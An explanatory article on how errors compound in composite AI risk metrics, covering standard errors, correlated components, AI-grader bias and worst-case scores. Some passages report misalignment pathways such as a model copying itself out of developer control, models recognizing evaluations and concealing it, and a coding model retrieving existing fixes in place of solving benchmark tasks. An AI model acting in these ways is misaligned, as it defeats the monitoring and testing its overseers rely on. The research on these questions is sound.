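# How uncertainty compounds in composite AI risk metrics

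## Composite risk metrics and the meaning of their error bars

A composite AI risk metric is a single score, risk estimate or verdict computed from several component estimates, such as test scores or experts' probabilities. AI developers use these metrics to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and outside evaluators and regulators use them to check that decision. Every component estimate has some error. Some ways of combining the components shrink that error in the final figure and others magnify it, and the size of the final error also depends on whether the component errors are correlated.

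Anthropic published one such verdict on September 1, 2026, alongside its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to its *System Card* (2026), a summary of safety and capability tests, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) is now "low rather than very low". The company attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The new rating first appeared in August, when Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covered it. The headline describes the rating fairly, but a one-word rating can't distinguish a rise in risk from a rise in the company's uncertainty.

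The one-word rating rests on a good deal of judgment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports it with eight main claims, under headings such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely". A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, reconstructs the arithmetic. In this reconstruction, Anthropic starts from the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior that safeguards fail to stop. It divides this into harm that someone engineers deliberately, harm that arises by an unlisted route, and harm that arises on its own through one of eight listed pathways, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control. It then splits the harm from the listed pathways by type of misalignment: the kind already observed, a severe kind that pervades a model's behavior without anyone knowing, and a severe unknown kind that shows up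 only in particular contexts. The harm from each type is the product of three factors, roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail.

That makes nine factors and two further terms. The ratings in the post's table are words ("high", "low", "somewhat low"), and one factor has no rating. Calculating an error bar for the combined rating requires numbers, and the method depends on which operation combines them.

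### Five ways to join component estimates

The most familiar way to combine components is a weighted average, which multiplies each component by a weight and sums the results, with the weights adding up to 1. The Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis works this way, though it measures capability, not risk. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in four categories, each counting for 25%. Raschka, in *aa intelligence index*, gives the category scores of one model, Mistral Large 4, as 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general tasks. The overall score is 26.0. *CORTEX* (2025) applies weights to risk, rating AI vulnerabilities on six components and giving severity the largest weight, 0.35.

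A worst-component score keeps only the lowest result. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) gives an example from a dashboard for evidence under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The dashboard can test each item under several conditions and count only the model's lowest score on that item. It then averages these lowest scores over a group of items.

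For harm that requires several things to happen in turn, the natural operation is a product along the chain of steps. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite a formula of this type from Wisakanto and colleagues:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, the chance of a step once the earlier steps have happened. Murray and colleagues at the research organization SaferAI use longer chains in their models of cyberattacks.

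Other risks are realized if any one of several scenarios happens. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed eight pathways to sabotage by a model, plus a heading for "other pathways", and any of them could lead to a catastrophe that would count. If the scenarios are independent, the chance of at least one happening is 1 minus the product of their separate chances of not happening. Eight independent scenarios at 1% each give 7.7%. The same calculation can also work in favor of safety. Part of Anthropic's August argument is a four-step chain: a misaligned model would probably make many attempts at harm, many of those would happen where the company monitors, monitoring would catch at least one, and staff could then act. The third step is an "at least one" claim whose probability is multiplied by those of the other steps.

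Finally, evaluators can combine many results into one verdict. Sometimes they apply a mechanical rule, such as "the model passes only if it passes every suite", but more often they use judgment. Anthropic, for example, used human-run and automated evaluations of biological and chemical risk, including one on designing RNA sequences. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the level in its framework at which a model could functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons.

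Real metrics often combine several of these operations. The EU-code dashboard, after taking minima and averaging them, can combine the resulting safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, both out of 100, as s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w. This is a weighted geometric mean, and the user picks the weight *w*. The dashboard then places the result in a grading band. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets 80 at w = 0 and about 57 (the square root of 80 × 40) at w = 0.5. The test results are the same in both cases, so an error bar that reflects only the tests leaves out the difference of about 23 points caused by the choice of weight.

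### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A verdict also needs a limit to compare the evidence with, and frontier AI developers have two main kinds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company's safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesizing a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A risk threshold is a limit stated as the probability and severity of harm. Murray and colleagues cite an example from aviation, the US rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,000 years of nonstop flying by a single aircraft.

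Most company frameworks use capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's reason is that capabilities are easier to measure, while AI has no long accident record from which to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and may fail in ways nobody has seen. Murray and colleagues object that a capability is only the source of a risk. Whether harm follows also depends on who would misuse the model, against which targets and by what route, and a capability test measures none of these. Both points seem right. A capability threshold makes the measured quantity more precise, but whoever sets the threshold must still judge how capability turns into harm, and the error bars on a test score don't include the uncertainty in that judgment.

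An evaluator can judge a model's risk to be low and still think it may have crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gives an outside evaluator's opinion of the models Anthropic had in mid-July 2026. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for the automation of AI research.

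### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

Suppose a developer runs ten safety test suites on a model, each with 100 items. A suite's score is the share of items on which the model behaved safely, and the model scores 0.80 on every suite.

Each 0.80 is a point estimate, a single best value without its uncertainty. The 100 items in a suite are a sample of all the items that its designers could have written, and with another 100 of the same kind the score might have been 0.77 or 0.85. The quantity the developer wants is the score the model would get on an endless supply of such items. Call it the true score. The standard error is the typical size of the random gap between the measured score and the true one. For a pass-or-fail test with independent items it follows from the score and the number of items:

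standard error = √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.04

The square root makes precision expensive. Halving the standard error to 0.02 would take 400 items per suite.

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors (1.96, to be exact) to each side of the estimate, here from 0.72 to 0.88. If the developer repeated the whole study many times, with fresh items each time, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true score. This share is called the method's coverage, and people often mistake it for the probability that the true score lies between 0.72 and 0.88. Coverage can fall below 95% when the formula's assumptions fail, for instance when many of the 100 items are near-copies of each other and so carry less information than 100 separate ones.

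Some published spreads are not standard errors in this sense. *CORTEX* gives one of its vulnerabilities, adversarial use of AI across the life cycle of infrastructure, a score of 0.512 with a standard deviation of 0.013. That spread comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs (1,000 in this case) and records how much the output varies. It therefore depends on the distributions chosen for those draws. If they are too narrow, 0.013 is too small, and nothing in the simulation would reveal the error.

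With ten suites, error correlation also matters. This is the degree to which the errors of two estimates move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If each suite has its own separately drawn items, the random errors are unrelated and the correlation is 0. If two suites share items, a lucky draw of easy ones raises both scores, and the correlation is positive. If the correlation between all ten suites were 1, the nine extra suites would do nothing to average out the error in the first. Suites or components often share data. For example, *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) points out that the three components of the SAFE AI compliance score all come from one test sample. Errors in judgments can be linked too. The first of Anthropic's eight claims is that models are poor at hiding what they do. Several of the others depend on it because they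 treat the absence of observed misbehavior as evidence of safety, so they weaken if it is wrong.

### Errors that more testing does not remove

The standard error covers random error only. A systematic error pushes results in the same direction each time and does not shrink with more test items. Suppose the model's true score on a suite is 0.75, but the automated grader passes one in five of the unsafe answers. This adds 0.05, raising the average measured score to 0.80. Increasing the number of items from 100 to 10,000 cuts the standard error to 0.004 and narrows the 95% interval to between 0.792 and 0.808, which makes it almost certain to miss the true score.

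Anthropic's test of whether Mythos 5.1 can run influence campaigns may have this type of error because its targets are simulated people. If they are easier to persuade than real people, every run will score too high.

A separate distinction concerns what the uncertainty is about. Some of it is chance variation in the world. If criminals launch ten AI-assisted attacks a year on average, one year may bring seven and another thirteen, even for an analyst who knows the average exactly. The rest is lack of knowledge: the analyst may not know whether the average is ten or a hundred. Murray and colleagues handle the second kind by asking experts for a most likely value and a range for each input, in place of a point estimate. Better evidence can narrow that range, while the swing from year to year stays. (The standard error of a test suite counts as lack of knowledge in this sense, although it arises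 from a chance draw of items, because more items reduce it.)

Lack of knowledge can also raise a risk estimate, which helps make sense of Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low". In a hypothetical example, an analyst is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and reports that figure. The analyst then comes to think there is a 10% chance that the analysis was badly wrong and the real figure is 1 in 100. The weighted average of the two possibilities is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900. The new estimate is about 11 times the old one, although the analyst still thinks 1 in 10,000 is the most likely figure.

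Each of the ten suites has a score of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.04 and a 95% interval from 0.72 to 0.88. The interval describes the random error in any one suite's score reasonably well. But the developer has to give a single verdict on the model based on all ten suites, such as that their average clears some limit or that every suite does, and needs to know how certain that verdict is.

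## Where the error in a single estimate comes from

The standard error of 0.04 on each of the ten suites comes from a general formula for pass rates. Score every item 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the true pass rate is p, these scores have a variance (the average squared distance from their mean) of p(1 − p), and averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

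standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Putting in p = 0.80 and n = 100 gives a standard error of 0.04. Nobody knows the true rate, so evaluators use the measured rate for p.

The standard error is largest at a pass rate of 50%. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, where a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the evaluator treats the results of two such models as independent, their scores must differ by about 11 points to tell them apart at the usual 95% level. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging several answers to each problem, reduces the necessary gap to between 2 and 4 points.

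### When a test finds no failures

The formula breaks down when a model passes every item, which is the result a safety tester most wants. With 100 passes out of 100, p(1 − p) is zero and so is the standard error, even though 100 passes don't prove that the model never fails.

The rule of three gives a more sensible limit. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would turn up only 5% of the time:

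(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) ≈ −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n.

A clean record on 100 items is therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean items, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000. Catastrophic failures matter even when they are very rare, and an ordinary test suite is far too small to rule them out by sampling alone.

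### Items that come in groups

Developers were slow to publish even these simple error bars. *Andrew Gelman on Uncertainty in AI Evaluations* (2025) followed up an earlier complaint that OpenAI reported the results of its catastrophic risk tests as single numbers without intervals. The post welcomed Anthropic's 2024 paper, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, but found that most system cards still had no intervals. Ted Sanders of OpenAI replied to Gelman that the company did measure error bars internally, but left them out of publications partly because of convention and laziness. He also pointed out that it is hard to say what the sample size is when a test has 150 questions in three topics and the model answers each question ten times.

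If a test asks 150 questions ten times each, n could be 1,500 or 150. For a model that scores 50%, the formula gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points with n = 1,500 and 4.1 points with n = 150. If the model answers any given question the same way all ten times, 150 is the right number, because the repeats add no information.

Most cases fall in between. When items come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Suppose one of the ten suites consists of 20 scenarios with five rewordings of each, and ρ is 0.5. The factor is √3, which raises the standard error from 0.04 to 0.07. If the rewordings always produce the same result, the suite provides only as much information as 20 independent items, and the standard error is 0.09. With no failures on the 100 items, the upper limit on the failure rate would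 then be about 14%, not the 3% given by the rule of three. In that case, adding items reduces the uncertainty only if they cover new scenarios.

### Variation between runs

A model can also give different answers to the same item, even when the evaluator changes nothing. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, and under two scaffolds, the software that supplies a model's prompts and tools and lets it act as an agent. They ran each combination ten times on the full set, for 60,000 attempts in all. For each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory removes the randomness,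 did not make the scores steadier.

Wang explains that the total variance of a score has one part from the choice of questions and another from the model's varying answers. With one attempt per question, the pass-rate formula already includes both, so adding this variation to it would count it twice. For the coding model DeepSWE-preview, which averaged 34.4% under one scaffold, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, and the ten runs had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Subtracting the squares and taking the square root leaves about 1.5 points for the choice of questions, so the two parts are about equal in this case. Averaging over many runs would remove only the part from the model's varying answers.

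Evaluators often rerun the same questions and report only the spread between runs, which is a mistake if the claim extends beyond those questions. *New Report* (2026), a summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which needs a wider interval. A safety claim is nearly always about the wider population, since users will not restrict themselves to the test questions. An evaluator also cannot reuse a figure for run-to-run variation from another test. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports repeated runs of two agent benchmarks, GAIA and FRAMES, in which stability varied with task difficulty and model ability.

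### Errors by an AI grader

Many suites need a grader to decide whether an answer is acceptable, and the grader is often another language model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, sets out what its mistakes do to a score. Call the share of good answers that the grader passes its sensitivity, and the share of bad answers that it fails its specificity. Then:

measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

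The grader in the earlier example, which passes one in five unsafe answers, has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.8, so a true rate of 0.75 was measured as 0.80. If this grader flagged no failures in 100 items, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3.75% instead of the 3% given by the rule of three, because the grader misses a fifth of failures.

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval for the corrected score:

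true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction removes the bias but magnifies the random error, because it divides by a number below 1. In the example the divisor is 0.8, so a standard error of 0.04 becomes 0.05. The standard error grows further once the evaluator includes the uncertainty in the sensitivity and specificity, which are estimated from a limited number of answers that people have checked.

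Real graders can have a much smaller divisor. Fiedler tested AI graders on answers by two small models to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. In biology, the grader Mistral Large had a divisor of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. The interval around 0.09 included zero, the divisor for a grader that guesses. In mathematics, the two models' true accuracies differed by 0.3 points, but the same grader's raw verdicts showed a gap of 4.6 points in the other direction. In one of the two subjects, correcting both models' results with error rates from one model's answers produced a confident result with the wrong sign.

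Even a basic error rate can be uncertain. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) puts one AI grader's error rate at 4.72% per checklist element, but the rate could be as high as 18.3% if every verdict the scoring program couldn't read counts as an error.

More test items do nothing about any of this. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, makes the point by splitting the variance of a score into parts, each with its own divisor. Simplified to two of them, the formula is:

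variance of the score = (variance between items)/N + (variance between graders)/M

Here N is the number of items and M is the number of graders. Suppose the ten-suite developer uses one grader, and that switching graders typically moves a score by 0.03. With 100 items, the full standard error is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05. With 10,000 items, it only falls to √(0.004² + 0.03²), or about 0.03. But if the developer ignores the grader, the reported interval shrinks to a tenth of its width at 100 items, and its coverage falls from 88% to about 20% if grader effects follow a bell curve.

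Messing found a milder version of this in real data, using matches from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Intervals built from one AI grader and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but coverage fell to 78% with 2,000. The "true" value was the average over three AI graders and five prompts, so even full coverage would not have shown that the graders were right.

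On the safety benchmark AILuminate, Messing attributes 43.8% of the variance to the choice among three graders. Another 29% came from graders disagreeing about particular items or reacting differently to the prompt wording. Three graders is a small sample for estimating a variance, but dropping any one of them left the grader-related share between 68% and 83%. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

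### Prompts, tools and the elicitation gap

Ordinary changes in prompt wording seem to matter less than they once did, at least on simple tests. Messing tried four wordings on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* varied the prompt and temperature on a 198-question science test, and scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on a test of that size. A bad prompt can still ruin a result. Messing's fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers ran on until the system cut them off. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

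Tools make a much bigger difference. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Bjarnason and colleagues found a larger gap for Devstral-2, which solved 63.5% of the problems with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. Sampling error on 500 problems is too small to explain a difference of almost 29 points.

An evaluator who had tried only the worse scaffold would have badly underestimated Devstral-2. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and what it can do. This error is systematic because a poor set-up can hide an ability but rarely creates one. In a test of dangerous capabilities, it makes the model look safer than it is, which is one reason to keep a safety margin below a threshold. Known improvements give only a minimum for the gap, since someone may always find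 a better set-up after the test. For example, Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference that the developer Minimax reported on an agent benchmark, depending on which programming interface connected the test to its model.

The estimate also depends on how many attempts the model gets. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the problems on average in a single try, but Bjarnason and colleagues found that at least one of five tries succeeded on 52.9% of them. The single-try figure is the relevant one for a company that wants reliable software, while the five-try figure applies to an attacker who can try five times and check which attempt worked.

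Refusals can also hide ability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises developers to separate a model's limits from its safety refusals. A model that is able to answer a question about pathogens but refuses can score the same zero as one that can't answer it, although a user who got around the refusal could get the answer from the first model.

### Models that recognize a test

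A test result is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it has recognized the test. Developers usually check for this by having an AI grader search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute that cast doubt on this method. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned being evaluated without prompting 11.0% of the time, and its successor Opus 4.6 only 2.3%. But when the institute asked the models after the interaction, detection rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6. The rate of spontaneous remarks is therefore a lower bound on recognition, and a fall in it doesn't by itself show that models recognize tests less often. The follow-up question may overstate recognition, since it may prompt a suspicion that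 the model didn't have during the test.

Detecting recognition from a model's internal activity would avoid both problems, but current methods cannot yet do this reliably. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a special symbol in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tested three families of detection methods that used no information about what the symbol meant. None reliably predicted which answers would contain it.

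Researchers still disagree about how much a model's recognition that it is being tested distorts its safety score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares two recent results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that written remarks about being tested had little causal effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Aranguri and Bloom found that such remarks raised the refusal rate of the model Kimi K2.5 on one safety benchmark. Both results could be right, because the studies used different models and tests. Evaluators can't currently quantify this error for a new model. Where it occurs, it probably affects every item with the same telltale features, so adding similar items would not reduce it.

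### Disagreement among experts

Some component estimates are judgments, like the probabilities that an expert panel supplied for SaferAI's models of cyberattacks. Averaging over more experts reduces the errors particular to each one, but not any error they share, for example from having read the same few incident reports.

Careful reviewers can disagree even on a fairly concrete question, such as how many tasks in a benchmark are defective. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249, or 34.1%. The reviews covered the same tasks, so sampling can't explain the gap of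 6.7 points. (The standard error of a 30% rate on 731 tasks would be only 1.7 points.) The reviews also differed on what was wrong. The engineers identified tests that let incomplete solutions pass as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

### Precise measurements of the wrong thing

OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. The best models' pass rate had by then reached 80.3%, which is surprisingly high given that some of the broken tasks reject correct solutions. A finding by Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, may explain part of this. Cursor checked how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved its SWE-Bench Pro tasks and found that in 63% of the successes the model had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out. When Cursor blocked access to the code's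 history and restricted the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Because the test had 731 tasks, the 95% interval around 87.1% would extend only about 2.4 points each way. That interval is sound for how often the model can produce a passing solution by any means, but far off as a measure of programming ability.

A safety test can go wrong in the same way if it leaves out some of what it should measure. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that contains no coded hate speech, so its results would be "precise and incomplete". Adding thousands more items of the existing kinds would narrow the interval further but wouldn't move it closer to the model's true rate of toxic output.

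Safety benchmarks are especially prone to this, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 of them. The team searched major machine-learning, language-processing and AI-ethics venues and preprints for papers that mentioned benchmarks alongside terms such as "safety", "bias" or "red teaming". They confirmed from the abstracts that each paper introduced a safety benchmark, then classified the benchmarks by the risks they covered, how they measured those risks and how they tied the results to the real world. A second team member checked each classification. New patterns stopped appearing after about 160 benchmarks, and the team continued to 210 to make sure. Stopping when no new patterns appear is a good way to find the range of practices, but it does not produce a random sample, so the review's percentages describe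 these 210 benchmarks better than they describe the field.

Of the 210 benchmarks, 166 (79%) used the proportion of pass-or-fail outcomes as their main or only measure. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels they chose. So on most of these benchmarks, a rude remark and a usable weapon recipe could each count as one failure.

Yu and colleagues also argue that benchmark designers treat observed frequencies as if they were calibrated probabilities. An event with a calibrated probability of 20% happens about 20% of the time in the situation the probability describes. A model's 20% failure rate on a test suite carries over to real use only if users send similar prompts in similar proportions. Suppose the suite consists of attempts to extract dangerous instructions. If one real prompt in 1,000 is such an attempt, the model fails in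 this way on about 1 prompt in 5,000. If one in 100,000 is, it fails on about 1 in 500,000. The benchmark score is 20% in both cases, and its standard error doesn't indicate which rate is closer to the truth.

The review recommends calling such results "observed frequencies" and combining them with data on what users send. It also suggests treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin. Using it as a lower bound seems right for a suite that leaves out important kinds of failure, but it doesn't hold for a suite of hostile prompts, where the failure rate per prompt can be thousands of times higher than in ordinary use.

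## Errors in averaged, weighted and worst-case scores

The developer with ten safety suites, each scoring 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04, could report their average, which is also 0.80. The standard error of that average is 0.013 if the suites' errors are uncorrelated and 0.04 if they are perfectly correlated, so the developer needs to know something about the correlation to put an error bar on the average.

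### The variance of a weighted sum

The error in a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the components' errors. With two components it is w₁e₁ + w₂e₂, where w stands for a weight and e for an error. Its square is:

(w₁e₁ + w₂e₂)² = w₁²e₁² + w₂²e₂² + 2w₁w₂e₁e₂

If each error averages zero over many repeated studies, the variance of the composite is the average of this square. The average of e₁² is σ₁², the square of the first component's standard error. The average of e₁e₂ is ρσ₁σ₂, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. The same reasoning works for any number of components:

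variance of the composite = Σ wₖ²σₖ² + 2 Σ wₖwₗρₖₗσₖσₗ

The second sum has one term for each pair of components, and it is zero if the errors are uncorrelated.

The formula becomes simpler when every component has the same weighted error, wσ = d. With p components, the first sum is pd². There are p(p − 1)/2 pairs, so the second sum is p(p − 1)d²ρ̄, where ρ̄ is the mean correlation across the pairs. Together they give:

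variance of the composite = pd² × (1 + (p − 1)ρ̄)

Relative to an interval that assumes independence, the correct interval is wider by a factor of √(1 + (p − 1)ρ̄).

Each weight in the average of the ten suites is 0.1, so d is 0.004. The table shows the half-width of the 95% interval around the average at four levels of correlation. The last column gives the actual coverage of the interval a developer would report if they assumed independence.

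| Mean correlation | Widening factor | Correct half-width | Coverage if the developer assumes independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.025 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.38 | 0.034 | 84% |
| 0.3 | 1.92 | 0.048 | 69% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 0.078 | 46% |

Even a weak correlation matters because it applies to all 45 pairs of suites. At a correlation of 0.3, the ten suites provide only as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Adding an unlimited number of suites of the same kind would reduce the half-width only from 0.048 to 0.043.

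A shared grader can easily produce a correlation of 0.3. In an earlier example, switching graders typically moved a suite's score by 0.03. If one grader marks all ten suites and shifts all their scores by the same amount, each suite has a total standard error of 0.05, and the correlation between any two is 0.03²/0.05², or 0.36. The average then has a standard error of 0.033, and the grader accounts for 85% of its variance.

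Errors in the component scores can also be negatively correlated, which makes an interval that assumes independence too wide. Suppose a composite averages a safety score with a helpfulness score, and the grader that assigns both sometimes mistakes a cautious answer for a refusal. Each such mistake raises the safety score and lowers the helpfulness score, so the errors partly cancel in the average.

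### Components measured on one test sample

Sokolov and colleagues studied how a shared test sample affects the interval around the SAFE AI compliance score. The score combines three metrics of a prediction model: accuracy, explainability (how much predictions change when features are removed) and robustness (how stable predictions are when inputs are disturbed).

They estimated the correlations between the three errors with a paired bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws a new sample from the test data, with replacement, so some rows can appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the score, and repeats the process many times to measure how much the score varies. The paired version calculates all three metrics on each new sample, 2,000 in this case, and so records how they vary together. Drawing separate samples for each metric would remove the correlations from the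 calculation.

The team checked the method in simulations where they knew the true score. They ran nine scenarios 1,000 times each, and the scenarios differed in their correlations and had between 100 and 800 test rows. The paired intervals contained the true score in 94.1% to 97.1% of runs, close to the intended 95%. For intervals that assumed independence, the range was 80.2% to 99.8%. These were too narrow when correlations were positive and too wide when correlations were negative. With three components that have equal weighted errors, a mean correlation of about 0.66 would reduce the coverage of such intervals to 80%.

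The effect was much smaller on real data. The team scored two models, a logistic regression and a random forest, on 300 rows of a well-known German dataset of credit applicants, and combined the metrics in four ways. Ignoring the correlations changed the width of the interval by at most about 3%. The interval was slightly too wide in seven of the eight cases and 1.26% too narrow in the eighth.

The effect was small partly because the components had very unequal errors. In a single-number version of the metrics for the logistic regression, the standard errors were 0.0294 for accuracy, 0.0069 for robustness and 0.00095 for explainability. In a plain average, accuracy would contribute about 95% of the variance if their errors were independent. Explainability and robustness had the strongest correlation, 0.43, but this hardly affects the result because neither contributes much error.

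The sign of the correlation also depended on how the team tested robustness. When they swapped extreme values of each feature between applicants, the correlation between errors in explainability and robustness was −0.14 for one model and −0.31 for the other. When they added random noise instead, the correlations were +0.54 and +0.47. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a correlation measured with one version of a test holds for another.

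Sokolov and colleagues found a much larger effect when they multiplied the scores of two agents. The first agent used the logistic regression and scored 0.913, and the second used the random forest and scored 0.906, so the product was 0.827. Both scores came from the same 300 applicants, and their errors had a correlation of 0.712. The 95% interval was 0.787 to 0.867, but assuming independence gave 0.796 to 0.857, which is 23.6% too narrow. The formula for sums gives almost exactly this result, because small relative errors add up when scores are multiplied. By that formula, the correct interval is √(1 + 0.712), or 1.31, times as wide as the one that assumes independence. This was a statistical illustration, and the agents did not actually interact. In a simulation of two checks on an agent, one before it acts and one after, the correlation was 0.31 and the interval that assumed independence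 was 11% too narrow.

The study also gives a rule for when evaluators can safely ignore correlations. If no pair of metrics in a composite of three has a correlation above 0.054, ignoring correlations understates the composite's interval by no more than 5%. For ten suites, the limit is 0.012. Few evaluators could show that their correlations are that small, so estimating them is usually better.

The paired bootstrap only detects errors that vary with the choice of test rows. It would not detect that a grader passes one in five unsafe answers on every suite, because the same mistakes appear in every resample.

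### Reporting the lowest score

An average can hide a weak spot, so the developer might prefer to report the lowest of the ten scores. Suppose the true score really is 0.80 on every suite. The measured scores scatter around 0.80, and the lowest is usually the one with the worst luck. With ten independent errors that follow a bell curve, the lowest is on average 1.54 standard errors below the true value:

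0.80 − 1.54 × 0.04 ≈ 0.74

The bias in the lowest score grows as the developer adds suites, and with 100 suites the lowest score would average about 0.70. The bias shrinks as each suite gets more items, and with 10,000 items per suite the lowest of ten scores would average 0.794. Positive correlation widens the interval around an average but reduces the bias in the lowest score. At a correlation of 0.3 the lowest score averages 0.75, and at a correlation of 1 there is no bias.

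The bias makes a safe model look slightly less safe, which may seem acceptable in a release decision. It is a bigger problem in comparisons, because a company that runs 100 suites will report a lower worst score than an equally safe company that runs ten. A company can also improve its worst score by testing less widely.

Taking the lowest result on each item and then averaging, as the dashboard for the EU code can do, has a related effect. If a model passes an item 90% of the time under each of five conditions, and the evaluator tries each condition once, the model passes all five only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Adding thousands of such items would make the 59% more precise but would not bring it closer to 90%. The score correctly estimates how often the model passes all five conditions, but it badly underestimates the pass rate under the worst condition, which is 90%.

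The gap between the best and worst results has the same problem, because chance tends to raise the best result and lower the worst. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) tested six measures that fairness researchers use to summarize differences in a model's performance between groups of people. In simulations of 5,000 people divided equally into between five and 150 groups, all six measures overstated the true differences, and the bias grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people. In one scenario, the model's true accuracy is 0.80 for each of 100 groups of 50 people. By chance alone, the gap between the best and worst groups would average about 28 percentage points.

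Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance between groups because its bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error

With 50 people per group and no true differences, the measured variance averages 0.8 × 0.2/50, or 0.0032. Subtracting an estimate of this sampling variance removes the bias. But in 1,000 simulations with equal groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance, with or without the correction. Each bootstrap sample adds random error to the error already in the data, and the correction subtracts only one of the two. Subtracting both raised coverage to 99.7%. On US census data, ordinary intervals suggested that a model's true positive rate clearly varied by race and age, while the doubly corrected intervals included the possibility of no difference.

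### Intervals near a tie

An interval around the lowest score can also miss the true value. If the developer adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, the interval misses 0.80 whenever any of the ten scores falls more than 1.96 standard errors below it. Each score has a 2.5% chance of falling that low, so the interval's coverage is about 0.975¹⁰, or 78%.

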